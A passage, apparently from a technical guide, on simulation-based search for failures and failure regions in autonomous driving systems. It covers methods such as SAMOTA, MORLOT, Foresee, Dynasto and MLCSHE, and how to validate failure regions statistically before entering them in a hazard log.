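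This rule depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the model predicts 0.8 ± 0.1 and the simulator returns −0.5, the model is overconfident, and the search will miss failures that the model wrongly rates as safe. The analyst can check how many simulated results fall within twice the stated uncertainty. If only 60% do, instead of the expected 95% or so, she should widen the uncertainties or go back to random runs for a while.

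SAMOTA, the method Ul Haq developed, picks the most promising and the most uncertain candidates separately and simulates both. From the table it would pick the third candidate, which has the lowest prediction, and the second, which has the largest uncertainty. It does this for every requirement the car has not yet violated. Then it takes the best 20% of the scenarios simulated so far, groups those that lie close together, and trains a small model for each group to search the area around it more finely.

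Ul Haq tested SAMOTA on Pylot, a driving system with several neural networks, against six requirements such as staying in the lane, avoiding pedestrians and reaching the destination in time. He ran each method in 20 sessions of two hours. SAMOTA ran more than 800 generations on its surrogates and found violations of significantly more of the six requirements than the other methods. In randomly chosen pairs of sessions, SAMOTA did better than random search about 81% of the time and better than MOSA about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The score counts how many different requirements the car violated, so it doesn't show which method finds more failures of one kind.

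SAMOTA was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes, when its surrogates had little training data. A version that started with the 587 combinatorial scenarios avoided this delay, but its lead over the ordinary version was gone after 80 minutes. Those scenarios took far longer to run than the two-hour session, so starting with them makes sense only if they have already been run in earlier tests.

### Changing the scene during the run

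In the methods so far, the analyst fixes the scenario before the run. On a real road, conditions can change during a drive, as when a lorry brakes or fog comes in. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) explain that ordinary search works poorly with such changes because it scores a scenario only after the run ends, and because the number of possible sequences of changes grows exponentially with the length of the run. With five possible changes at each of 40 steps, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences.

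Reinforcement learning builds the sequence one step at a time. A program called an agent observes the state of the scene, makes a change and receives a reward if the change brought the car closer to a failure. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 10 to 15 m away and the entry for making it brake is 2.0. The agent tries this action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best entry is 5.0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 for later rewards, the new entry is 2.0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5.0 − 2.0) = 2.35. After many runs, the table shows which change is most dangerous in each state. To keep the number of states small enough for a table, the analyst divides distances and speeds into ranges. If the ranges are too wide, the agent can't distinguish states that call for different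 actions.

MORLOT combines Q-learning with MOSA's method of tracking requirements. At each step it favours the change that brings the car closest to violating the requirement already nearest to violation, and it drops a requirement once the car has violated it. Ul Haq and colleagues tested MORLOT in the CARLA simulator on Transfuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available system on CARLA's leaderboard. Over more than 600 computing hours, it was significantly more effective than MOSA, FITEST and random search, with a large effect size. That result is from 2022 and covers a single driving system.

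Adaptive stress testing uses the same idea. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating simulator disturbances as the agent's actions, and cites its use on aircraft collision avoidance and on perception in cars. The reward can also favour likely disturbances, so that the agent looks for plausible routes to failure rather than extreme ones.

### Starting from near misses

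Most runs pass, and the methods above use little more than their scores. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, build new tests from the passed runs. Their program, Foresee, uses recorded positions, speeds and steering to find moments when another road user's path crossed the car's or nearly did. It ranks these moments by risk, cuts a clip of six or ten seconds around the riskiest, and simulates four variants of each clip. In a variant, the nearest road user becomes a different model of vehicle or gets a random steering angle.

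Naziri and Stocco applied Foresee to two driving systems in CARLA, using 103 routes that InterFuser had passed and 111 that Transfuser had passed. They compared it with random choice of the moment and with SelfOracle, which picks moments whose camera images look unusual. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average number of collisions over three repetitions was:

| Driving system | Foresee | SelfOracle | Random |
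|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 93.7 | 65.0 | 32.7 |
| Transfuser | 28.3 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

Naziri and Stocco report that Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice across both systems, but nearly all of that gain came from InterFuser. On Transfuser, the advantage was very small by their measure of effect size. Picking moments when another road user was near led to 34 collisions on Transfuser, compared with Foresee's 28, but it used 384 moments instead of 179.

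For InterFuser, trying every second of every route took 66.5 hours and found 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours. Foresee also worked well after DriveFuzz, a program that changes whole scenarios. DriveFuzz found 33 new failures of InterFuser in two rounds, and Foresee found another 31 on routes that still passed. For Transfuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee found another 17.

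A clip restarts the car mid-drive, which assumes that a car that passes the whole manoeuvre would also pass when restarted from any point in it. Li and colleagues call this property determinacy, and most of the eight autopilots they tested lacked it or the consistency between harder and easier scenarios described earlier. The analyst should therefore run each clip unchanged first, because a crash in that run may be caused by the restart.

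### Collisions that no driver could avoid

A search for low robustness values tends to move towards scenarios in which the car can't stop in time even with a perfect detector. In the evolutionary example, crossover produces a scenario with the pedestrian 24 m ahead, just beyond the 23.3 m that the car needs to stop. If a mutation moves her to 22 m, the scenario gets a negative robustness value and becomes a parent. Within a few generations, much of the population may have the pedestrian closer than the stopping distance, and the analyst would see almost only short-distance collisions.

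The minimum distance described earlier, which rises with speed, excludes these scenarios. When a collision involves moving traffic, she can repeat the run using the true positions of all road users instead of the detector's output. If the car still crashes, the detector did not cause the collision. To show that a collision was avoidable, she can look for different settings of the same driving system that would have prevented it. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this test to Calò and colleagues.

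Foresee has no such check. It ensures that a new vehicle fits into the gap between its neighbours, and it places vehicles slightly above the road so that they don't collide with invisible objects in the simulator. These measures prevent impossible scenes, but the random steering value can be anything CARLA accepts, so a neighbouring car may swerve straight into the car under test. Side collisions were the most common type, and some of them may have been unavoidable, so the collisions counted above are not necessarily all faults of the driving system.

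Dynasto checks whether each crash is valid as part of the search. Its agent drives one other vehicle on a two-lane motorway and tries to make the car under test crash. After a crash, Dynasto checks the recording against three rules in signal temporal logic. It rejects the crash as invalid if the other vehicle cut in too close, braked too close in front, or accelerated behind the car in the same lane. The agent gains 30 points for a valid crash and loses points for an invalid one, in proportion to how far it fell short of the safe distance.

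When both vehicles are in the same lane, the safe distance is the difference between their braking distances, plus the distance the car travels during its reaction time, plus a fixed 5 m. Humeniuk and colleagues assume braking at 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 s. If the car drives at 25 m/s and the other vehicle cuts in at 20 m/s, the safe distance is (25² − 20²)/10 + 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 32.5 m. A crash is therefore invalid if the other vehicle cuts in 20 m ahead, but can count as a failure if it cuts in 40 m ahead.

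The limit has to suit the braking that the road allows. If both vehicles can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe distance rises to 38.1 m, and under the original limit a crash after a cut-in at 35 m would wrongly count as the car's fault. Rules can also be too strict. As written, the third rule covers the whole run up to the crash, so it rejects a crash in which the other vehicle accelerates behind the car early on, then overtakes, cuts in at a safe distance and brakes. The analyst should check a sample of rejected runs as well as accepted ones. Humeniuk and colleagues adjusted their rules using 50 hand-labelled scenarios.

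Dynasto first trains an agent to cause valid crashes, then uses an evolutionary search to vary the starting positions, lanes and speeds while replaying the agent's recorded actions. The experiment used HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, and two small controllers that receive positions and speeds instead of images, so it tested driving decisions and not a detector. Every method had 4,000 runs, and Dynasto used 3,000 of its runs to train the agent. Each comparison had at least ten repetitions.

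Evolutionary search found more valid failures than random search or an older reinforcement-learning agent that was rewarded for any crash. The older agent probably did worse because invalid crashes also earned it a reward. An agent with the validity rules in its reward found more valid failures than evolutionary search, and Dynasto found 60% to 70% more than that agent alone. The choice of which crashes to reward therefore mattered more than the choice between reinforcement learning and evolution.

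### Many copies of one failure

Once a search has found one crash, it can easily produce a hundred near-duplicates by moving the pedestrian a few centimetres each time. To limit this, Dynasto discards a new starting configuration during the search unless it differs from the earlier ones by at least 1.5% per parameter on average. After the search, it compares the relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before each crash and removes failures that are nearly identical.

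The remaining failures can still have much in common, so Dynasto also groups them by their sequence of events. It converts each recording into a sequence such as "nothing, cut-in, nothing, braking, crash". The distance between two sequences is the number of events one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For example, "nothing, cut-in, braking, crash" is at distance 1 from the first sequence, because deleting the second "nothing" from the first makes them equal. Dynasto links each failure to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for smaller distances, and looks for groups with many strong links within them and few to other failures.

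Grouping the failures reduced about 200 per controller to about 12 patterns. In one, the car failed to brake when the vehicle ahead slowed down, and in another it changed lanes into a vehicle beside it. These patterns describe what happened in the crash but not the range of conditions that produces it. To find that range, the analyst must search for the hazard boundary, which is the border of a failure region.

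### A search stuck in one place

The analyst can also use the number of groups to judge whether a search is stuck. If the last 200 runs added 40 failures but no new group, the program is probably finding the same weakness repeatedly. In Dynasto's second step, choosing the starting conditions by evolution gave 31% more failures than choosing them at random for one of the two controllers, but the number of groups did not differ significantly for either controller. When a search is stuck, the analyst can use some of the remaining simulations to try random scenarios, test the surrogate's most uncertain candidates, or restart the search with the known group excluded.

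A search can also get stuck on one part of the car. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, ran two search programs on Pylot for six hours each and worked out which module had caused each failure:

| Search program | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | Not due to a single module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 |

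Wang and colleagues conclude that a search without access to the modules may be biased towards the weakest one. But the two search programs led to different modules, so the choice of program must also affect the result. An analyst who wanted to test the detector would have learned little from either program.

MoDitector reads the output of every module during the run and searches for scenarios in which the chosen module makes large errors and the others make small ones. On average, it found 55.3 failures due to perception alone, compared with 18.3 for the best of the other methods, which were not designed for this task.

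### Matching the method to the budget

These experiments used different cars, simulators and scores, so choosing between the methods is still partly a matter of judgement. The number of runs is the main constraint. Dynasto's 4,000 runs would take two to four weeks on one computer if each took five to ten minutes, as runs in CARLA do.

| What the analyst can afford | What she wants to vary | Suitable method | What she must be able to read |
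|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen slow runs | Any number of parameters | Random sampling, or part of a combinatorial set | Pass or fail |
| Dozens to hundreds of slow runs | Perhaps 10 to 30 parameters, fixed before the run | Surrogate model | Robustness values |
| Thousands of quick tests | Many parameters, fixed before the run | Evolutionary search | Robustness values |
| Thousands of quick runs | Traffic or weather during the run | Reinforcement learning | The state of the scene at each step |
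| Several hours and a stock of passed drives | Road users near the car | Near-miss search | Recorded positions and speeds |
| Several hours and one suspect module | Traffic and weather | Module-directed search | The output of every module |

The upper limit of 30 parameters comes from benchmark problems that Ul Haq cites, not from driving tests. With more than 30, the analyst can first use random runs to find which parameters affect the robustness value, then leave the others out of the surrogate.

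### Why neuron coverage is weak evidence

None of the methods in the table needs the network's weights, which suppliers often keep secret. A tester with access to them can measure neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test activates. Neurons are the small units that make up the network's layers, and a neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a set threshold. The measure is modeled on code coverage, and several tools, such as DeepXplore and DeepTest, alter images to raise it.

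If the tests activate 950 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 95%. Reordering the images does not change this number, although their order determined whether the eight missed images in the earlier example led to a collision. Coverage also does not account for which neurons were active together, or for the car's speed or brakes.

Even errors in a car's modules are a poor guide to failures of the whole system. Wang and colleagues found that between 1% and 45% of module errors led to a system failure, depending on the module and on how large an error had to be to count. Neuron coverage is a less direct guide still, since an active neuron need not produce an error.

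Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise judge that tests based mainly on neural coverage give limited evidence about a system's safety. This is the view of specialists after a seminar, not an experimental result. Low coverage can still be a useful warning. If a thousand test images activate only 40% of the neurons, the analyst should check whether the images leave out conditions such as rain or night.

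## From single failures to failure regions

A search might return a list of 40 collisions. In one, the car drives at 14.2 m/s at dusk while a pedestrian in dark clothes stands 27.3 m ahead. This exact scenario will almost never occur on a real road. If the developers train the detector on images from it, the detector may find this pedestrian and still miss one standing at 27.5 m. The developers also can't exclude just this scenario from the operational design domain, and nobody can estimate how often cars will encounter it.

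An engineer can do more with a failure region than with a single failure. A failure region is a part of the tested space in which the share of failures exceeds a stated threshold. Such a claim might be that more than 10% of runs at dusk and above 13 m/s end in a collision. The system's makers can then lower the speed at dusk, and they can use new runs to test the claim. The claim needs a threshold because hardly any part of the space is completely safe or completely unsafe. Sharifi and colleagues point out, for example, that pedestrians in CARLA move at random, so passes and failures can occur side by side.

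### Fitting rules to passed and failed runs

The analyst can start with the runs she already has. A decision-tree program splits these runs into two groups by a condition on one parameter, then splits each group again. At each step it tries every parameter and every limit, and keeps the split that best separates passes from failures. It can measure how mixed a group is with 2p(1 − p), where p is the group's share of failures. This gives 0 if all runs in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them failed.

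Suppose 200 random runs include 30 failures, so p is 0.15 and the measure is 0.255. A split by light gives 50 runs at dusk with 24 failures and 150 other runs with 6. The average of the two groups' values, weighted by their size, is 0.182. A split by the pedestrian's clothes gives two groups of 100 runs with 17 and 13 failures, and the average hardly changes, at 0.254. The program therefore splits by light first. Within the dusk runs, it finds that speed matters most:

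| Group | Runs | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other light | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Dusk, up to 13 m/s | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Dusk, above 13 m/s | 30 | 21 | 70% |

With a threshold of 10%, fast driving at dusk is clearly a failure region. Slower driving at dusk failed in three of 20 runs, but 20 runs are too few to decide whether it is one too. The same technique can describe error regions, as SEDE does with simulated images that a network gets wrong.

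Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, built trees during the search instead of after it. They tested an industrial emergency braking system in a simulator, with nine parameters for the weather, the road, the car and one pedestrian. Their program, NSGAII-DT, runs NSGA-II for a few generations and builds a tree from the results. It then continues the search only inside the groups in which more than half of the scenarios failed, and builds a new tree from all the runs so far. One early tree divided 1,200 scenarios like this:

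| Group | Scenarios | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Straight or sloping road, or the tightest bend | 636 | 2% |
| Wider bend, pedestrian slower than 7.2 km/h | 152 | 16% |
| Wider bend, faster pedestrian, walking direction of 218.6° or more | 182 | 28% |
| Wider bend, faster pedestrian, walking direction below 218.6° | 230 | 69% |

Only the last group exceeded the 50% threshold. That threshold suits a search, which should concentrate its runs where failures are dense, but it is far too high for a safety analysis. With a threshold of 10%, three of the four groups would be failure regions.

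In 15 sessions of 24 hours, NSGAII-DT found 731 distinct failures, while NSGA-II without trees found 411. The regions also shrank from an average of 17.2% of the space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last. A region's size is the product of the shares of each parameter's range that it keeps. A small size can therefore be misleading, because a region that keeps 80% of each of nine ranges makes up only 13% of the space.

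It is harder to say how many of the system's failures lie in these regions. In one later tree, three regions covering 8% of the space contained about 72% of the failures found, but they also contained 43% of the runs, because the search had concentrated there. About 20% of the runs outside the regions failed too. If those runs were representative of the remaining 92% of the space, the three regions would contain less than a quarter of all failures. But many of those runs came from earlier searches in wider regions, so they were not representative either, and the true share is unknown. The last trees classified 77% of all scenarios and 89% of the failures correctly, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured this on the same unrepresentative scenarios from which the program had built the trees.

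They also showed three regions to three senior engineers at IEE, their partner company. In one region, the car drives faster than about 36 km/h around a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 m while a pedestrian crosses slowly. The engineers found this plausible, because a pedestrian on a bend enters the camera's view late and leaves the system little time to brake. They suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning to the driver.

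A missing failure region can also point to an error in the testing. In early results, bends did not appear in any failure region. The researchers traced this to an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output, which had caused them to label some collisions as passes. The definition of a failure also affects which regions appear. In this study, a collision counted only if the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h and the system was more than 50% certain that it had recognised a pedestrian. An analyst who wants to know when a detector misses people would have to drop the second condition, because it excludes those cases.

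### Getting better rules from the same number of runs

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, use surrogate models to label most scenarios without simulating them. They train seven types of surrogate and use the one with the smallest average error on held-out runs. If it predicts a robustness value of 8 with an average error of 2, the whole range from 6 to 10 is positive, so they record a pass. If it predicts −1 with the same error, the range from −3 to 1 crosses zero, so they simulate the scenario and retrain the surrogates. This margin is thin because many individual errors exceed the average. Still, for 12 requirements on models fast enough to check every label, only 1.4% of the labels were wrong on average.

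A rule-learning program derives a failure model from the labelled scenarios. The model is a set of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the system fails". Jodat and colleagues tested the rules on new random inputs for 16 requirements. Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of all failures that the rules predict.

| How the program chose its scenarios | Precision | Recall |
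|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with surrogates labelling most of them | 72% | 88% |
| Near the estimated border, located by a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Near the estimated border, located by logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| At random, all simulated | 57% | 83% |

Many labels across the whole space, each needing little compute, worked better here than runs near the border, which one might expect to be the most informative. The systems were aircraft control models and a network router, none of which had a learned component. Robustness may change more abruptly in systems with a neural network, and surrogates would then predict it less well.

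Some of the rules described failures that were not the system's fault. For example, an aircraft's autopilot was required to reach the desired altitude within 500 seconds. The program found that the autopilot fails if the pilot keeps the nose pointing down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, it can't climb under those conditions. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious. The analyst can exclude the whole region from later searches instead of rejecting its failures one by one. She should still pass the rule on, since a pilot or a broken sensor could produce these inputs and the system may need a safeguard against them.

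In an ordinary tree, each condition compares one parameter with a fixed limit, so every region is a box. Stopping distance rises with the square of the speed, and a tree can only approximate this curve with many small boxes. The analyst can avoid this by adding a calculated parameter, such as the pedestrian's distance minus the stopping distance. Jodat and colleagues did something similar for the router by adding up the traffic in several classes. The resulting rules showed that quality suffered when three of the classes together exceeded 75% of their joint maximum.

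The parameters should also be knowable before the drive. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) found that programs predicted a lane-keeping system's failures best when they used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering, though the behaviour is known only during or after the run. Knowing that the car steered sharply and left the lane may help an engineer find the fault, but the makers can't exclude that behaviour from the operational design domain as they can exclude bends tighter than 20 m.

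### Pairs on either side of the border

A tree's limits depend on which scenarios were run, so they may miss the true border of the failure region. The analyst can locate the border more precisely with pairs of similar scenarios in which one passes and the other fails. Suppose the car passes at 10 m/s at dusk and fails at 16 m/s with everything else unchanged. She tests 13 m/s, then keeps testing the midpoint of the half that has a pass at one end and a failure at the other. After five of these runs, the passing and failing speeds are less than 0.2 m/s apart.

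This method works on one parameter at a time. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) search for such pairs across many parameters with a program called DeepJanus. The two inputs in each pair must be similar, but the pairs should be far apart so that they trace different parts of the border. In their experiments, DeepJanus characterised the border better than DLFuzz, an existing tool. Developers can use these borders to compare two networks trained for the same task, because the better network should fail only on more extreme inputs.

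Comparing a failed run with a similar run that passes can also help explain the failure. In *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) look for the smallest change to a failed run's inputs that makes it pass. They use a learned model to suggest changes, replay each one in the simulator, and derive a rule for safe inputs from the changes that work. In one example, the failure is an engine exceeding 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. The rule keeps the throttle at or below 54.5% for about the first 7 seconds, but it also restricts the brake and the throttle after 16 seconds, which can't have prevented the earlier violation. An analyst can find such unnecessary conditions by undoing each change separately and rerunning the scenario.

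Sharifi and colleagues object that a pair need not lie near the hazard boundary. If 3% of the runs in some area fail with no pattern, every failure there has dozens of passing neighbours. A search for pairs will then find "borders" throughout the area, even though its failure rate is well below a 10% threshold. To check whether a pair marks a real border, the analyst can run 50 random scenarios close to it. If one or two fail, the pair marks an isolated failure. If about half fail, and the failures lie mostly on one side, it marks a border.

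### Searching for a border that is not sharp

Sharifi and colleagues built this sampling of the surroundings into the search itself. Their method, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), looks for points whose neighbours fail about as often as the threshold allows. Each point combines a scenario with a sequence of outputs from the learned component, here an object detector. The search program generates these outputs itself, rather than taking them from the detector, and feeds them to the rest of the driving system.

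In their experiment, a scenario has seven parameters, such as the weather, the time of day and the shape of the road. The detector's output consists of up to two objects, each shown as a box that appears in the image, moves in a straight line and disappears. Eleven values describe each object: its type, the times at which it appears and disappears, and four coordinates each for the first and the last box. The scenario and the output together have 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 dimensions. If the detector loses a pedestrian for 0.8 s, the output could represent her as two objects, one that disappears when the detector loses her and another that appears when it detects her again.

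An ordinary evolutionary search would treat all 29 values as one individual. MLCSHE keeps two populations, one of scenarios and one of output sequences, which evolve separately but receive their scores together:

1. The program creates ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences and simulates all 100 combinations.
2. For each combination simulated so far, it looks up how many of the neighbouring combinations failed and calculates a fitness value, which is lower the closer their share of failures is to the threshold.
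3. Each scenario receives the best fitness that it reached with any output sequence, and each output sequence receives the best fitness that it reached with any scenario.
4. From each population, the program sets aside the best member and up to two random members that differ enough from it and from each other. It then breeds new scenarios from scenarios and new output sequences from output sequences.
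5. It combines the new scenarios with the output sequences set aside, and the new output sequences with the scenarios set aside. It simulates these combinations and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

To find neighbours, the program measures the distance between two combinations on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages the share of differing categories (such as the weather) and the difference between the numerical values as a fraction of their ranges. If a quarter of the categories differ and the numerical values differ by 10% of their range, the distance is (0.25 + 0.10)/2 = 0.175.

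Suppose k of a combination's n neighbours failed, so the observed share is p̂ = k/n. With few neighbours this share is uncertain, so the program calculates a Wilson interval, a range that should contain the true share in about 95% of cases. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p̂ + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))

The program then takes the end of the interval that lies further from the threshold T:

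fitness = max(|upper end − T|, |lower end − T|) / max(T, 1 − T)

The division keeps the value between 0 and 1. Sharifi and colleagues illustrate the formula with a threshold of 0.05 and two combinations:

| | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.1 ± 0.05, so 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.5 ± 0.1, so 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Largest difference from 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Fitness | 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 | 0.55/0.95 = 0.579 |

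The first combination is closer to the boundary, so the search prefers it.

The fitness, where lower is better, also improves as the evidence grows. With a threshold of 0.1, two failures among 20 neighbours give a failure rate exactly at the threshold, but the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30 and the fitness is 0.22. With 20 failures among 200 neighbours, the failure rate is the same, the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.15, and the fitness falls to 0.05.

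### What 1,300 simulations found

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE in CARLA on Pylot, the driving system used in the SAMOTA and MoDitector experiments. The requirement was to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front, and the threshold was a 10% failure rate. They compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm that used the same fitness formula. They ran each method 10 times, with 1,300 simulations per run.

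They counted distinct boundary points. To count, a point's fitness had to be below a chosen closeness value, and its distance from every other counted point had to exceed a second value. With that distance at 0.2, the average counts were:

| Closeness | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
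| 0.15 | 82.0 | 26.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 101.6 | 29.8 | 17.0 |

At a closeness of 0.10, MLCSHE found about three times as many points as the genetic algorithm, and random search found almost none. The comparison slightly favours MLCSHE, because Sharifi and colleagues tuned its settings on two benchmark problems but took the genetic algorithm's settings from the literature. This difference in tuning is unlikely to explain a threefold gap, but the result covers only one driving system.

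No method could have succeeded at a closeness of 0.01, because both ends of the interval would have to lie within 0.009 of the threshold. That requires about 4,300 neighbours, more than three times the budget. A closeness of 0.03 requires about 470. The genetic algorithm reached this a few times, probably because it concentrates its runs in a small area, whereas MLCSHE spreads them out.

The loosest closeness values have the opposite problem. If a point has 16 neighbours and none of them failed, its interval runs from 0 to 0.19. The lower end is further from the threshold than the upper end, at a distance of 0.10, so the fitness is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. At a closeness of 0.15 or 0.20, this point counts as a boundary point although nothing near it failed. The counts in the last two rows may include points from deep inside safe areas, which might be one reason random search suddenly does better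 there. A closeness of 0.10 excludes such points, but still accepts any interval that lies between 0.01 and 0.19.

### How far to trust the boundary points

The Wilson interval is valid if the neighbours are independent random draws from the area around the point. Sharifi and colleagues assume this, but their neighbours come from a guided search, in which new combinations inherit values from old ones. Suppose 20% of the combinations in one half of a neighbourhood fail and none in the other half, so the true failure rate is 10%. If the search places 80% of its runs in the half with failures, about 16% of its runs will fail. More runs split the same way would narrow the interval around 16%, not 10%.

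Near-copies also make the interval too narrow. Four failures among 40 independent neighbours give an interval of 4% to 23%. If the 40 neighbours are really ten combinations with three near-copies each, the evidence is closer to one failure in ten, which gives an interval of 2% to 40%. The analyst can check a few boundary points by drawing 100 new combinations at random from the neighbourhood of each. If the new failure shares scatter evenly around the old ones, the search has probably not distorted them much. If most are lower, the search has concentrated on failures and the real boundary lies elsewhere.

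The neighbourhood radius also matters, but the article gives no value for it. A large radius collects more neighbours but mixes safe and unsafe areas, which blurs the boundary. The analyst can recalculate the fitness of all stored points at half and twice the radius without running new simulations. The most reliable points are those that stay close to the threshold at every radius that gives them enough neighbours.

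Even if all 57.5 points are correct, they may trace most of the boundary or only a small part of it. MLCSHE was still finding new points when the budget ran out, so it had not found them all. A second search from a different random start gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose both searches find 57 points, and only ten of the second set lie close to a point from the first. If all parts of the boundary were equally easy to find, there would be about 57 × 57/10 = 325 points in total. The true number is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the same easier parts.

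### Borders that survive retraining

MLCSHE never runs the detector, so its boundary describes what the rest of the car can tolerate. The braking example shows the same kind of boundary on a small scale. With a pedestrian 30 m ahead, braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 s, the longest miss that the car can absorb depends on its speed:

| Speed | Longest miss |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.87 s |
| 12 m/s | 1.20 s |
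| 15 m/s | 0.45 s |
| 16 m/s | 0.24 s |

Any combination of speed and miss above these values leads to a collision, whichever detector caused the miss, so the table remains correct if the developers retrain the detector but would be out of date if they changed the brakes or the planner.

The region "dusk, above 13 m/s" depends on the detector's weights. After retraining, the detector may handle dusk well and fail in low sun instead. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023), a method for systems with a learned controller, has the same limitation. It divides a simplified version of the system's states into a grid, labels the cells by how well simulated runs satisfied the requirement there, and counts how often the system moves between cells. All of this comes from runs with one trained controller, so developers have to rebuild the grid when they replace the controller.

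A boundary over invented outputs has drawbacks. No detector would produce some of the outputs, such as a lorry gliding steadily across an empty sky. Sharifi and colleagues correctly point out that these do no harm because they never occur in operation, but simulating them uses up the budget. The invented boxes also follow a path set before the run, so they don't change with the view when the car brakes, as a real detector's boxes would. And the boundary alone doesn't show how often a particular detector makes the errors that matter. Sharifi and colleagues intend it mainly for a safety monitor, a program that watches the car during operation and switches to a fallback when it comes too close to the boundary. They do not expect people to read an explanation from the points.

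The two kinds of border can be used together. For each version of the planner and brakes, the analyst can determine once which missed detections the car can't recover from. Then, for each new detector, she looks for the conditions that cause such misses. She can start with recorded images, because a car that hasn't yet detected a pedestrian keeps driving as before, so a recorded approach shows roughly what the detector would see. The conditions she finds form an error region, and she then uses closed-loop runs to check whether it is also a failure region.

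### Checking a region on fresh runs

The runs used to find a failure region can't confirm it, whichever method was used, because the program chose the region's limits to fit those runs. In the first example, 21 of 30 fast runs at dusk failed. Some of that 70% is probably luck, since the program tried many limits and kept the one that most clearly separated failures from passes.

The analyst therefore draws new scenarios at random, from the same ranges and with the same constraints, without any guidance from a search. Suppose she runs 100 inside the region and 400 outside:

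| | Share of the space | New runs | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, above 13 m/s | 15% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Everything else | 85% | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |

The precision is 52%, with a Wilson interval from 42% to 62%. This is well below the original 70% but far above the 10% threshold, so the region still counts as a failure region.

To calculate recall, she has to weight the results by the size of each part, because she took a larger share of runs from the region than its share of the space. The region contributes 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.078 failures per random run, and the rest contributes 0.85 × 0.035 = 0.030. The recall is 0.078/0.108, or 72%. Without the weights, she would have calculated 52/66, or 79%, and overestimated the share of failures that fall in the region.

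Precision also depends on how common failures are in the sample. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues chose 6,122 lane-keeping tests from a collection of more than 32,000 so that half were failures. The even split helps a program learn, but it makes precision higher than it would be if failures were rarer. Suppose a rule flags 88% of all failures and wrongly flags 10% of all passes. In a sample that is half failures, its precision is 90%. If only 5% of runs fail, the same rule flags 4.4 failures and 9.5 passes in every 100 runs, and its precision is 32%.

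Fresh runs can also show what is wrong with a region:

| What the analyst sees | Likely cause | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The share of failures in the region falls below the threshold | The program fitted chance patterns in too few runs | Collect more runs and require larger groups before a split |
| Failures occur mainly in one half of the region | A limit is in the wrong place | Move the limit, using pairs to locate it, then draw new runs |
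| Failures outside the region have something in common, such as striped barriers | There is a second region | Fit a new tree to the runs outside the first region |
| Failures outside have nothing in common | A parameter that nobody recorded may be responsible | Repeat some of them with every simulator setting fixed |
| A danger that engineers expected does not appear | The labels may be wrong | Replay known collisions and check their labels |

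If she changes a region based on the fresh runs, those runs are no longer fresh, and she needs another set to check the new version. The 500 runs in the example take about 42 hours at five minutes each. She can save time by checking precision first, since 100 runs inside the region are enough to reject a bad region. Most of the time goes to runs outside the region, where failures are rare, but she needs those runs to find the failures it leaves out.

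## Entering failure regions in the hazard analysis

In the fresh runs, the car hit the pedestrian in 52 of 100 scenarios at dusk and above 13 m/s. The makers still can't decide what to do about this region, because they don't know how often cars will enter it, how serious the collisions will be or which part of the car has to change. The analyst works this out in the hazard log, the record in which a project lists each hazard with its causes, its risk and the measures against it. Her entry starts like this:

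| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Dusk, speed above 13 m/s, pedestrian in the lane |
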